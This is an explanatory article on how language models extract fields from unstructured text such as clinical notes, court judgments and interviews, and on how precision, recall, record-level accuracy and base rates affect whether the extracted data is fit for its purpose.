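# What language models can reliably extract from unstructured text, and where accuracy claims fail

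## How information is extracted from text

Information extraction turns text into values for named fields, such as a dose or a date. It requires a text and a schema, which lists the fields to fill and gives the type and description of each. The text is usually unstructured, meaning that no predefined data model organises it. Hospital notes, research papers, contracts and interview transcripts are mostly unstructured. The extracted values fit the columns of a table.

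*MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction* (Grishman, 2025) illustrates the task with two made-up sentences of business news. Fred Flintstone becomes technology chief of a bank in 2031, and the next year he marries and becomes chief executive of another. A schema for executive appointments might have fields for person, company, post and year. The two sentences would then yield two records, each a set of field values that belong together. The marriage would be left out because the schema has no field for it. Even this simple example requires more than copying, because the second record needs a name where the text has only "he", and 2032 where the text has "the next year".

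Extracting information from documents into a table makes it easier to count and search, and doing so has become cheap. The pipeline in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) ran the model DeepSeek V3-0324 over 328,605 court judgments and used a later version to correct some of the fields. The total cost was about $1,150, or roughly a third of a cent per judgment.

Information extraction is decades older than language models. From the mid-1960s, Naomi Sager's group at New York University worked on programs to extract facts from hospital discharge summaries, and the US Navy later adapted their system to reports of broken ship equipment. In 1987 a Navy research centre, with support from the defence research agency DARPA, began a series of contests called the Message Understanding Conferences. Each team received sample messages and, from the second contest on, a template of slots to fill (now called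 a schema). The teams built their systems and ran them unchanged on new messages, and the organisers scored the output against a hand-made answer key. *Message Understanding Conference* (Grishman and Sundheim, 1996) reviews the results. The template grew from 10 slots in 1989 to 47 in 1993, when the best system found 57% of the values in the key. In 1995 the best system found 96% of the names of people, organisations and places, but the best result on whole events, such as one executive replacing another, was 47%. Those systems relied mostly on hand-written patterns. Later systems used trained taggers, which learn from annotated examples to mark each word as, say, the beginning of a drug name. *Twenty-five years of information extraction* (Grishman, 2019) traces the change from hand-coded rules to neural networks. A tagger needs new annotated examples for each new task, but *Large Language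 Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that a prompted language model could work with few or none. On 20 abstracts of clinical trials, a GPT-3 model given only an instruction identified the treatments under comparison with 85% accuracy, while a tagger trained on 4,800 labelled examples reached 35%.

### A note and six fields

Take an invented note of the kind a doctor types between two patients:

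> Seen 4 March. Started metoprolol 25 mg after last visit, stopped two weeks later, dizzy. Father had MI at 60.

Metoprolol is a drug for high blood pressure and heart conditions. MI stands for myocardial infarction, or heart attack. Suppose a researcher studying why patients stop taking metoprolol wants to extract six fields from this note and thousands like it.

| Field | What the note offers | Correct answer from this note alone |
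|---|---|---|
| Drug | States it | metoprolol |
| Dose | States it | 25 mg |
| Reason for stopping | Implies it | dizziness |
| Stop date | Counts from a start date that only another document could supply | null |
| Patient's own history of heart attack | Nothing; the heart attack is the father's | null |
| Allergies | Nothing | null |

That dizziness was the reason for stopping treatment is an inference, but a fairly safe one because "dizzy" comes right after "stopped." The stop date can't be determined from the note alone. Treatment stopped two weeks after it began, but the note dates the start only to the "last visit," and the date of that visit is in an earlier record.

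A null explicitly marks a field for which the text gives no value, so it is more informative than leaving the field out. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of experiments on a metal-coating process, reports that some outputs lacked whole fields. A missing field could mean that the article never discussed the item or that the model overlooked it. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for complex schemas, therefore distinguishes a null from a missing field. It also distinguishes omissions, where the text has a value but the output lacks it, from invented values, commonly called hallucinations, which the text does not support.

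The practice of explicitly marking empty fields predates language models. Halgrim, Xia and colleagues (2011), in *A cascade of classifiers for extracting medication information from discharge summaries*, used reference answers from a 2009 contest, and those answers had "nm" in every empty field. The contest's guidelines also excluded any drug listed under headings such as "FAMILY HISTORY" or "ALLERGIES". Such a rule would keep a father's illness out of a patient's record in documents with headings, but the invented note has none.

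### From file to database

A text-only language model can't read PDFs, scans or spreadsheets directly, so the first step is to convert them to text. *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* (Wiest, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital pipeline that takes the text directly from files that contain it and otherwise uses optical character recognition, software that identifies letters in an image. The pipeline also splits long documents, by default at 14,000 characters.

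Errors in converting a page to text carry over into the extracted data. In four of the 100 pathology reports that Wiest and colleagues tested, character recognition had garbled a poor scan or handwriting. One "N1", a code for cancer in nearby lymph nodes, had become "N:", and the model returned the wrong characters. If a scan of the invented note turned "25 mg" into "2.5 mg", a model that received only the text would return 2.5 mg, and the text would contain no sign of the error. Some pipelines skip the conversion and pass the page image to a model that accepts images.

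The next step is to write a prompt that combines an instruction, the schema and the text. In their prompt, Wiest and colleagues explain the cancer-staging codes, tell the model to drop a prefix that pathologists add, and ask for "not mentioned" if the report has nothing on the resection margin (the edge of the removed tissue). Field descriptions provide much of this guidance. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the schema to a coding sheet that defines every variable, and point out that a user can change the output by rewording a description, without touching the code. For the invented note, "Whether the patient, not a relative, has had a heart attack; null if the note does not say" is a much better description than "history of heart attack", which is weak.

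Then the model generates its answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In 2022 Agrawal and colleagues still had to write small programs to convert the model's loose prose into a list. Current systems usually ask for JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values, and many of them constrain the generation itself, so that the model can produce only what the schema permits. A correct answer for the note would look like this:

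```
{"drug": "metoprolol", "dose": "25 mg",
 "reason_for_stopping": "dizziness", "stop_date": null,
 "own_heart_attack": null, "allergies": null}
```

According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs* documentation, the model will not omit a required field or return a value outside a fixed list of options, unless it refuses on safety grounds or reaches the length limit before finishing its answer.

The program then checks the output's format, which matters most when nothing constrained the generation. It checks that every field in the schema is present and holds a permitted kind of value. *From Judgments to Issues* describes such a check on every judgment. For HUGO-CS, some outputs were valid JSON but dropped fields or added new ones. The researchers used spelling similarity to find out whether an unexpected field was an expected one under the wrong name.

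The last step is to store the record as a row in a table, ideally with a link to its source. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs the whole sequence without human intervention. It monitors journals for new papers on perovskite solar cells, extracts the details of each device, and stores them in a public database with the paper's identifier. It has added 7,816 devices from 2,582 publications to an earlier collection compiled by hand.

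### Precision, recall and F1

To score an extraction, evaluators compare it with reference answers, usually made by people. Precision is the share of extracted values that are correct. Recall is the share of the values in the text that the system extracted. The second Message Understanding Conference worked out both measures in 1989, and they have hardly changed since.

Suppose a model gets the drug and the dose right, returns null for the reason, gives 18 March as the stop date, answers "yes" to whether the patient has had a heart attack, and returns null for allergies. It has extracted four values, two of them correct. The reference answers contain three values.

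- Precision = 2 / 4 = 0.50
- Recall = 2 / 3 = 0.67
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A system with perfect precision that finds a tenth of the values has an ordinary average of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.18.

None of these figures includes the correct null for allergies, but accuracy does. *Large Language Model and Knowledge Graph-Driven AJCC Staging of Prostate Cancer*, a 2025 study, defines accuracy as the share of all predictions that are correct, which here is three out of six. A program that returned null for every field, whatever the note contained, would have the same accuracy and a recall of zero.

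Measured accuracy depends on what counts as a match. Halgrim and colleagues required exactly the same stretch of text, so "dizziness" would not match "dizzy". ExtractBench offers exact matching for identifiers, a small margin of error for amounts, and equivalence of meaning, judged by a language model, for free text.

Scores also vary a great deal between fields. In 2011, Halgrim and colleagues' trained taggers reached an F1 of 93% on doses but 47% on reasons for taking a drug, and the people who annotated the summaries had also agreed poorly on reasons. The system's F1 over all fields together was 87%, which obscures this gap. These results don't show how well current models find reasons. Small recent models do very well on fields that a document states outright. Megahed and colleagues had four reviewers check the manufacturer, vehicle models and model years that gemma4:e2b and gpt-5.4-nano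 extracted from 30 recall notices, and 98.6% of the 720 ratings were "correct".

Precision and recall trade off, and a builder can choose which to favor. Shabih and colleagues favored precision because they preferred a gap in the database to a wrong number. On 20 papers describing 101 solar cells, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1, all from 2025, each had a precision above 0.9 in every group of fields.

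F1 can hide errors on yes-or-no fields because it ignores correct "no" answers. Wiest and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, to determine whether the resection margin was free of tumour. F1 was 0.92, but the false positive rate was 93%. When the reference answer was anything other than tumour-free, the model nearly always answered tumour-free. F1 was still high because most margins in the sample were clear. The field would have been close to useless for a study of patients with tumour left at the margin.

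### Why an unsupported value can look right

At each step of its answer, a language model computes how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one, often the most likely. That text includes the note, which makes "metoprolol" the most likely continuation after the field name "drug", so the model's answer is correct.

An answer can be likely without being supported by the text, though. The note contains "4 March" and "two weeks later", so 18 March is a likely answer for the stop date, even though the doctor wrote on 4 March that the patient had already stopped. "MI at 60" makes "yes" likely for the heart attack field unless the model connects the words to the father. The note doesn't mention allergies, but medical notes so often record "no known allergies" that a model trained on them may well produce it. Megahed and colleagues give an industrial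 example in which a maintenance report records that a motor overheated but gives no cause. The right answer for the cause is "unknown", but a failed cooling system is the plausible guess.

Format constraints don't stop a model from filling in values that the text doesn't support, because they only ensure that each value is of a permitted kind. A badly designed schema can even force this error. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extraction from images, includes a prompt with rules for required fields that the model cannot fill. The model should use the schema's default value if there is one. If there is no default and the field has a fixed list of options, it should choose the first. It may use null for a text field only where the schema explicitly allows it. Under these rules, a required heart attack field with the options "yes" and "no", in that order and with no default, would be filled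 in as "yes" for every patient whose note doesn't mention whether they had a heart attack.

Some invented values can be detected because they fall outside known limits. Shabih and colleagues discard any solar cell whose recorded efficiency exceeds the Shockley–Queisser limit, the theoretical maximum for such a device. A clinic can set similar limits on doses and dates, and a rule that no recorded stop date may fall after the visit would catch the 18 March date. But a heart attack wrongly recorded in the history of a patient on metoprolol breaks no such rule, and the only way to find that error is to check the note to see whose heart attack it was.

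## What "unstructured" means

Unstructured data is usually defined as data without a predefined data model. A table of bank transactions has such a model, because someone decided beforehand that every row would hold an account, an amount and a date. Discharge letters and photographs don't have one. IBM's introduction, *What is unstructured data?* by Jonker and Gomstyn, lists text documents, social media, images, audio files and instant messages as examples, and says unstructured data makes up 90% of the data that enterprises generate.

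The more common figure is 80%, and its origin is unclear. In 1998 the bank Merrill Lynch wrote only that some estimates ran that high. John Mancini, a past president of the information management association AIIM, describes in *Deconstructing a Content Management Urban Legend* how he tried to trace the figure but found only an attribution to a 1998 report by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand. AIIM's archives had no copy, and nobody produced one when offered a free membership. Mancini later asked 500 senior executives to guess the share in their own organisations, and the average was 63%. An earlier survey, described in TDWI's *Unstructured Data* (2007), gave 31% unstructured, 22% semi-structured and 47% structured. TDWI serves data-warehousing professionals, who work mostly with structured data, and it acknowledged that this probably lowered the unstructured share.

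Both surveys collected guesses. It also isn't clear what the percentage is a percentage of. An hour of video takes up more storage than a long contract but may contain far fewer facts that anyone would put in a table. *Generative AI Models in Time-Varying Biomedical Data*, a 2025 review, still applies the 80% figure to electronic health records, and AIIM's *Why We Should Rethink the Term "Unstructured Data"* repeats a range of 80% to 90%.

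For someone deciding whether a model can extract their data, the percentage matters less than the variety of material it covers. Under this definition, a one-page PDF invoice and ten years of hospital notes are both unstructured.

### Five ways in which documents differ

Documents differ most visibly in layout. Some have tables, headings and labels, others are plain prose, and many fall in between. *Large language models for structured cardiovascular data extraction*, a 2025 study from Leiden, for example, used heart reports that cardiologists had written in a semi-structured format.

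Texts also differ in whether they use standard terms or abbreviations, slang and misspellings. *ScheMatiQ* (Levy, Habba and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that drafts a schema from a research question and then fills it in. On biology papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a precision of 98% for the detection method but 71% for the source organism. About 60% of the organism errors came from copying the paper's own word, such as "Mouse", where the reference answers had "Mus musculus".

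An answer may also be explicit or implied. One field in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) records whether a driver refused testing. A judgment that reports a breath measurement implies that the driver did not refuse, and the schema has to specify whether the model may draw that inference. Sometimes the inference depends on a convention outside the text. The reference answers Levy and colleagues used for US court rulings list all nine justices for every Supreme Court decision, because a justice not named in the opinion is presumed to have joined the majority. Their system listed only the justices named in the text.

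Scatter is the number of places a reader has to look for the answer, which may be in one passage or spread over many documents. Even within a single document, the relevant part can be small. In *ExtractBench*, the credit agreements averaged 137 pages and were 682 times as long as the data to be extracted from them, compared with ten times for the research papers.

Finally, sources may conflict. The 2025 biomedical review warns that free text in a health record can contradict the record's structured data.

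The table shows where five familiar kinds of document usually fall. Individual documents vary.

| | Layout | Wording | Explicitness | Scatter | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Labels and a table of items | Standard terms | Nearly everything stated | One or two pages | High; the sums can be checked |
| Annual report | Headings, tables and long prose | Standard accounting terms | Figures stated, outlook often implied | One long document with many notes | Mostly high |
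| Research paper | Headings, tables and prose | Technical terms and the authors' own abbreviations | Results stated, some methods left to cited work | One paper and its supplement | Mostly high; abstract and tables can differ |
| Interview transcript | Turns of speech | Everyday speech, slang, unfinished sentences | Much implied | Many turns of one conversation | Speakers change their minds |
| Full hospital chart | Forms, lab tables and prose | Abbreviations and typing errors | Some stated, some implied | Dozens or hundreds of documents | Notes can conflict |

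These properties vary independently. A Reddit post has almost no layout, but "I'm 45" states an age as clearly as a form would. In *Learning to structure data from user-generated thematic corpora*, Avram, Glickman and Yom-Tov (2026) had two people fill in fields for the same health forum posts. The two agreed perfectly on fields with a single value, such as age, but their agreement score was only 0.45 out of 1 on free-text fields, such as emotional state, even though the layout was the same for both kinds of field.

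### Three meanings of "fully unstructured"

People who call their data fully unstructured may mean different things. Often they mean free text that states the answer to a fixed question. Much of the medical evidence concerns this case. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (March 2026), a model filled in a standard research form from radiation-oncology notes. On the test set it matched the routine records 83.8% of the time, though a manual review found that about 7.5% of those records were themselves wrong. The Leiden study used 1,000 reports of coronary angiograms and 1,000 of heart ultrasounds. *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* (September 2026) concludes that large models show substantial promise on "unstructured text". Its texts were all reports of one kind of procedure,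 and the researchers had chosen the variables beforehand.

Benchmark designers usually remove questions without a clear answer before testing begins. A second benchmark named *ExtractBench*, published in July 2026 for business documents, requires every field to have a clear expected value, because otherwise a low score might reflect a badly posed question. This is sensible for comparing systems, but it means the score describes performance only on questions that the designers have already screened.

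Others mean that the question is fixed but the answer is spread across unsorted documents. The stop date for metoprolol in the invented note is a small example, because the start date is in an earlier record. The problem is larger in real charts. In the cardiac registry study by Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, a question had between 14.6 and 89.2 candidate sources on average, depending on its topic. A model has to find the right documents and reconcile them before it can extract the answer.

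Still others have no schema. They have 600 interviews or a shared drive full of reports and want the system to decide what is worth extracting. *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025), a survey, calls this schema-free extraction and divides it into two branches. In structured generative extraction, the prompt leads the model to build a schema as it goes. In open information extraction, the system collects whatever entities and relations it finds. *Zero-Shot Open-Schema Entity Structure Discovery* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither a schema nor labelled examples. It extracts entities with their attributes, then enriches, refines and unifies the results.

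### Extraction without a schema

Scoring the same documents with and without a schema gives the clearest measure of what the schema contributes. Iyer, De Nobili and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trallie* with two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-27B. Their 1,400 documents were 100 clearance files for medical devices and 100 pages from each of 13 film and university websites. Average F1 on the three collections ranged from 90 to 97% when the researchers supplied the field names and from 50 to 80% when the system had to discover the fields.

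To discover fields, the model proposes a list for each of ten documents, and the program keeps the 20 most common names. Much of the lost accuracy came from those names. The F1 score for discovered fields, unlike the other F1 score, counts a value as correct only if its field name also matches. If the model called a field "director" and the reference answers called it "Directed by", every correctly extracted director counted as an error. On pages from the film site Rotten Tomatoes, Qwen3.8-27B scored 20%, but it scored 92% when the researchers matched fields by their values instead of their names.

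Iyer and colleagues fixed much of this by telling the models in the prompt to reuse the documents' own labels and copy values word for word. Qwen's score for discovered fields on the device files rose from 23 to 80%, while its score with the field names given barely moved, from 97.0 to 97.2%. But this fix depends on the documents having labels, which an interview transcript lacks. Iyer and colleagues describe their tool as one for "unstructured" collections, yet elsewhere in the same paper they call such labeled web pages "semi-structured".

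Keeping the most frequent fields is also a decision about what matters. It suits a film catalogue, but in a collection of patient interviews it would drop a serious side effect that three people in a thousand mention.

Without labels, researchers have to compare a model's choice of fields with people's choices, and people differ. Avram and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, over 1,000 posts from each of five Reddit health forums. It proposed fields, merged those with similar meanings, and repeated the process until the ten most common fields stopped changing or it had done ten rounds. Two people each read 20 posts per forum and proposed ten fields of their own. The model's fields matched theirs 61% of the time, about as often as the two people's fields matched each other (62%).

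Experts with a defined research problem also disagree about what to extract. In *Schematize*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2026) asked seven Polish legal professionals to write down every question that a dataset of court judgments should answer. Three experts worked on each of three research problems: drug offences, medical errors and personal rights. They wrote 29 questions on average, and one expert's list covered only 53.8% of another's.

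Sawczyn and colleagues then measured how many of the experts' questions an automatically generated schema could answer. A single call to GPT-5.4 produced schemas that covered 36%. Adding a short exchange in which the researcher answered a model's questions about scope and purpose raised this to 64%. The full system, which also criticises its draft and tests it on real judgments, reached 79%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the exchange. The experts had read the same exchange before writing their questions, which put a model without it at a disadvantage, but that disadvantage supports the point that the judgments alone did not contain the information about what to extract. The percentages depend on another model's decisions about which questions a schema covered, and nobody checked those decisions against human ones. The measure also doesn't penalise schemas for useless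 fields.

Levy and colleagues found something similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It proposed generic fields, such as the judge's name, when given only a research question, and broad fields that often had little to do with the question when given only the documents. When given both, it recovered all the fields in schemas that experts had made for 89 court decisions and 96 biology papers, except two broad miscellaneous ones. Experts rated the relevance of the fields it added at 3.6 out of 5 in law and 4.2 in biology. The question also determines what each row of the table represents. For the same court decisions, a question about judges needs one row per judge, while a question about cases needs one row per ruling.

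Researchers most often start without categories when they analyze interviews. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek v4-pro, the same 15 interviews on each of six themes. Each model wrote a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and rules for applying them. Average codebook length ranged from 15 to 25 categories across models. The models then applied codebooks to all 668 interviews. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, repeated runs of one model with its own codebook agreed at 0.76 to 0.92. Different models using one shared codebook agreed at about 0.69. A study that used only one of these models would look quite reliable, and its readers couldn't tell that another model would have drawn different distinctions. Tamme and colleagues had no human analysis to compare with,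 so they couldn't say which codebook was best.

Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, compared how GPT-5.4 and five human coders sorted 903 survey answers from PhD students into categories they devised themselves. The study scored agreement by whether the model and the human coder put the same answers together, with 0 for random grouping and 1 for identical grouping. The average was 0.61 for detailed categories and 0.54 for the broader themes built from them. Agreement ranged by question from 0.35 on how to improve students' finances to 0.85 on the closing "anything else?". Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show whether two people would have agreed any better.

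### Why recall needs a schema

Recall can't be calculated without a schema, because the schema determines how many values the system should have extracted, which is the denominator.

If a system returns metoprolol, 25 mg and dizziness from the invented note, its recall is 3 out of 3 for the researcher who wants to know why patients stop taking the drug. A geneticist who studies inherited heart disease would want the affected relative, the illness and the age at which it occurred. The note gives these as father, heart attack and 60, so the same output has a recall of 0 out of 3.

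Recall is hard to measure when a model is asked to extract "everything in the note", because facts in prose have no natural count. "Stopped two weeks later" could be one fact, or two if the stopping and the interval are counted separately. Precision is easier to measure, because a reader can check whether the note supports each extracted value even if nobody specified which values were wanted.

Schema-free extraction doesn't come with a list of correct items, so researchers who want to calculate recall have to get one from another source. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond to pushy users, three models read 40 transcripts without a codebook and covered 90 of the 97 passages that the author had marked, a recall of 93% relative to one reader. The models also produced codes that the author had not thought of, and recall doesn't measure whether those codes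 were valid.

In *SCOPE and SCION*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) converted the schemas of 24 public datasets to a standard format and used them as the target. Their system scored higher than the original schemas did because its output was closer to that format. They point out that this does not make the system's schemas better than the ones people designed.

Tamme and colleagues report coverage, the share of passages that received at least one category, and say that it isn't recall. Very broad categories can cover nearly every passage, especially in a codebook like theirs, which included a category for anything relevant that fitted nowhere else.

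Without a schema, omissions go unnoticed. In *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) argue that a schema defines what a system must keep and what it may ignore, so a program can detect that a required field is missing. They work for a company that builds schema-based memory for AI systems and have an interest in the conclusion, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

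### From "unstructured data" to "our data"

Organisations that consider using these models often rely on a short argument:

1. Language models can handle unstructured data.
2. Our data is unstructured.
3. Therefore language models can handle our data.

The evidence for the first premise comes largely from free text of a known type, where someone chose the fields in advance and the answers appear explicitly in the text. If "unstructured" means text like this, the premise is often true. The second premise uses the standard definition, which fits the hospital chart and the 600 interviews but doesn't specify whether the answers are explicit, whether they are in one place, or whether anyone has chosen the fields. The conclusion doesn't follow because "unstructured" means different things in the two premises.

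If "unstructured" means anything without a data model in both premises, the first premise is far too strong. On the same film pages, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 93% with the fields given and 53% without them. If the word means only free text with fixed questions and stated answers, the first premise is safer, but somebody has to check the second by reading a sample of the organisation's own documents. AIIM's article shows how easily this step is missed. It says that generative AI lets people work with such data "as it is", and its examples include querying a document, which starts with a question, and analysing thousands of survey responses, for which there may not yet be any categories.

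Better models should weaken this objection when the question is fixed and the difficulty lies in bad spelling or scattered notes, because they can read and search the text better. But if nobody has chosen which fields to extract, even a stronger model has to guess the purpose of the extraction unless it prompts the user for it.

Another reply is that the word "unstructured" is a mistake, because all text has structure. Potter (2014), in *There's No Such Thing as Unstructured Data*, argues that information can have structure without being in a database field. Bill Inmon, a writer on data warehousing, argues in TDWI's *Why Do We Call Text "Unstructured"?* (2016) that text has spelling, grammar and an order of thought, without which nobody could understand it. He explains that computer professionals use the word differently from the dictionary, and that text counts as unstructured in computing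 because its structure is too complex for a computer to use.

The reply is right that language has structure. "Unstructured" describes how a text relates to a piece of software, not whether the text is orderly. The structure of language also helps explain why extraction works, since language models can now use much of what Inmon thought was out of reach. But grammar differs from a schema. In the invented note, word order connects "dizzy" with "stopped", but no rule of English determines whether a database about metoprolol should have a column for the father's heart attack.

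## What makes an extraction useful

The purpose of a database determines both whether it should have a column for the father's heart attack and whether an extraction is accurate enough. An extraction is useful for a purpose if people do better with it, despite its errors, than with the alternative, which may be reading everything themselves or having no data.

Most uses of extracted values fall into four groups. People use them to find documents to read, or as a draft that somebody checks against the source. An organisation may load them into a database without anyone checking them. A value may also trigger a decision, such as a payment or the refusal of a claim.

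Suppose a model makes two mistakes with the invented note about metoprolol. It records the father's heart attack as the patient's own, and it misses that the patient stopped taking it because of dizziness.

| Use | Effect of the invented heart attack | Effect of the missing reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding documents to read | Someone opens a chart for nothing | Nobody opens a chart that belongs in the study |
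| Draft for a person who checks | The checker deletes it after looking at the passage | The checker has to reread the note to notice |
| Database nobody checks | Every later count includes a false case | The record looks like one from a note that gives no reason |
| Triggering a decision | An insurer raises the patient's premium | A safety alert about the drug doesn't go out |

Recall matters most when the goal is to find documents. Low precision only means more reading, which is tolerable as long as the retrieved set stays much smaller than the whole collection. Petrov and colleagues point out that near misses are acceptable in search but not in stored records, because later steps treat a stored value as fact.

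A draft extraction is useful if checking and correcting it takes less time than starting from the source. Invented values are fairly easy to catch when each value links to the passage that supposedly supports it. Omissions are harder to catch because they leave no link to follow, so the checker can find them only by reading the whole document, which the draft was meant to make unnecessary.

If nobody checks a database, both missing and wrong values stay in it, and errors that lean in one direction bias later statistics. The builders of the solar-cell database preferred gaps to wrong numbers, which suits a scientist looking up the efficiency of a device but works much less well for someone counting how often laboratories tried a technique.

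When an extracted value triggers a decision, accuracy on the few fields that determine the decision matters more than average accuracy. For example, an insurer might automatically pay claims below $5,000. If the model reads a $37,000 claim as $36,000, a person still reviews it, but if the model reads it as $3,700, the insurer pays without review.

### From correct fields to correct records

Suppose a model gets 98% of fields right and each record has 50 fields. If errors are independent, 36% of records (0.98⁵⁰) would be free of errors. With 20 fields per record, 67% would be. For 95% of the 50-field records to be free of errors, the model would need to get 99.9% of fields right.

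Errors are rarely independent, though, and the field score alone shows very little about how they are distributed across records. At 98% field accuracy, records with 50 fields contain one error each on average. Those errors could make every field wrong in 2% of the records and leave the other 98% perfect, or they could be spread one to a record and leave none perfect.

In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) measured both scores on four datasets. They work for Cleanlab, which develops software to detect extraction errors. One dataset consists of short texts containing personal details, with 56 possible fields, most of them null in any one text. GPT-5, a 2025 model, got 97.9% of the fields right and 46% of the texts entirely right. If the errors had been independent, only about 30% of the texts would have been entirely right,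 so the errors clustered. There were about 1.2 errors per text overall, but about 2.2 in each text that had any. Some clustering is expected because one confusion can make two fields wrong. For example, a model that puts an examination date in the field for date of birth has invented a birth date and omitted the examination date.

Clustering is much harder to see in insurance claims. Petrov and colleagues tested 2026 models on a cleaned version of Goh and Mueller's claims dataset. They scored single fields, whole objects (such as the policy or an insured car) and whole claims, where one wrong value anywhere counts as failure. A sample claim in the original dataset has 20 fields, so the last column shows what the whole-claim score would be if errors were independent across 20 fields.

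| Model | Field F1 | Objects fully correct | Claims fully correct | Claims expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 97.2% | 89.2% | 61.7% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 96.4% | 84.0% | 44.0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 83.3% | 42.7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 79.2% | 34.0% | 37% |

The last column is approximate because F1 isn't quite the same as accuracy and claims vary in length. Still, three of the four models did slightly worse than they would have if errors were independent. One possible reason is that some fields are harder than others. Errors in one difficult field, spread across many claims, make more claims wrong than the same number of errors concentrated in a few documents.

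The field score also depends on what counts as a field. For the original version of these claims, Goh and Mueller divided each claim into only four large fields, each with several values. GPT-5 got 76.7% of those fields and 30% of whole claims right. The large fields help explain why its field score is far below GPT-5.4's 95.2% F1, even though its whole-claim score is close to GPT-5.4's 34%.

Petrov and colleagues argue that checking each field and retrying the failures would solve most of the problem. With 97% accuracy per field and 20 fields, they calculate that two attempts per field would raise the share of correct records from 54% to 98%. The calculation assumes that the check catches every wrong value and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. When they added a second model as a judge, their own system's share of fully correct claims rose from 50.0% to 62.7%,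 but Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 61.7% in a single pass.

Whole-record accuracy is also the wrong standard for many uses. A researcher counting the reasons patients stop taking metoprolol needs only one field to be right. An insurer paying a claim needs the policy number, dates and amount all to be right for the same claim.

### Rare conditions

A model that classifies patients can have high accuracy and still be wrong about most of the patients it flags. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model doesn't flag. Suppose both are 95%, and 100 of 10,000 patients have the condition. The model would flag 95 of those 100 patients and 495 of the 9,900 without the condition, so about 84% of the patients it flags would not have it.

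- Of the 100 patients who have it, the model flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 who don't, it flags 5%, or 495.
- Of the 590 flagged patients, 95 have the condition, or 16%.

If 10% of the patients had the condition, 68% of the flags would be right, even though the model would be no better.

Improving sensitivity hardly helps, because the false flags come from the 9,900 healthy patients. A model that caught all 100 cases would still be right in only 17% of its flags. For 90% of the flags to be right, specificity would have to rise to about 99.9%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, since a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99% of patients.

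This model is very useful to someone looking for patients to study, because it narrows 10,000 charts to 590 and misses only five of the 100 cases. In a database that nobody checks, the same 590 flags would include about five false cases for every true one. If each flag triggered a letter telling the patient about a diagnosis, 495 people would receive a false diagnosis.

### When checking pays

Checking a value pays when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of the check:

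error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught > cost of checking

Suppose 2% of extracted values are wrong, and a checker paid $30 an hour catches 80% of the wrong ones. If each check takes 30 seconds, it costs $0.25 and prevents 0.016 errors on average, so checking saves money if an error costs more than about $16. A wrong publication year in a search index costs less than that, while a wrong dose in a patient's record can cost far more.

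If a better model reduces the error rate to 0.2%, the break-even loss rises to about $156. Better models therefore make it harder to justify checking everything, although each remaining error does as much damage as before.

Goh and Mueller describe companies in which people handle the 1% to 5% of cases where the model is least trustworthy and leave the rest to automation. Their own benchmark suggests that this share is often too small. In the best result for any model on any of the four datasets, 23% of documents still contained an error. A reviewer who read 5% of all the documents would miss most of the faulty ones, however well the software chose them. Reviewing that few could still be enough if most of the errors didn't matter for the intended use.

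The loss per error is usually the hardest number to estimate, and it doesn't always fall on the organisation that pays for the checking. If an insurer wrongly rejects a claim, the customer loses the money, so an insurer that counts only its own losses will check too little.

### How regulators judge fitness for purpose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide when health records from routine care, which it calls real-world data, are good enough to serve as evidence about a drug or medical device. For drugs, its main guidance on such records is *Real-World Data*, final since July 2024. According to Al-Faruque (2024), in *FDA finalizes guidance on RWD from electronic health records*, the guidance clarifies how companies should choose and validate the variables in a study. It also recommends quantitative methods for analysing misclassification, or putting patients in the wrong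 category. *Real-World Data Back in the Spotlight at FDA*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, lists the discussion of AI among the few changes from the 2021 draft.

This approach validates the variable used in the study, so a general benchmark score would not be enough. Suppose a company uses a language model to extract the reason for stopping metoprolol from doctors' notes. It would need to compare a sample of the extracted reasons with the charts, estimate how often the model misses or invents dizziness, and calculate how far those errors could move the study's result. The calculation above shows how large the effect can be for a condition that affects 1% of patients, even with 95% sensitivity and specificity.

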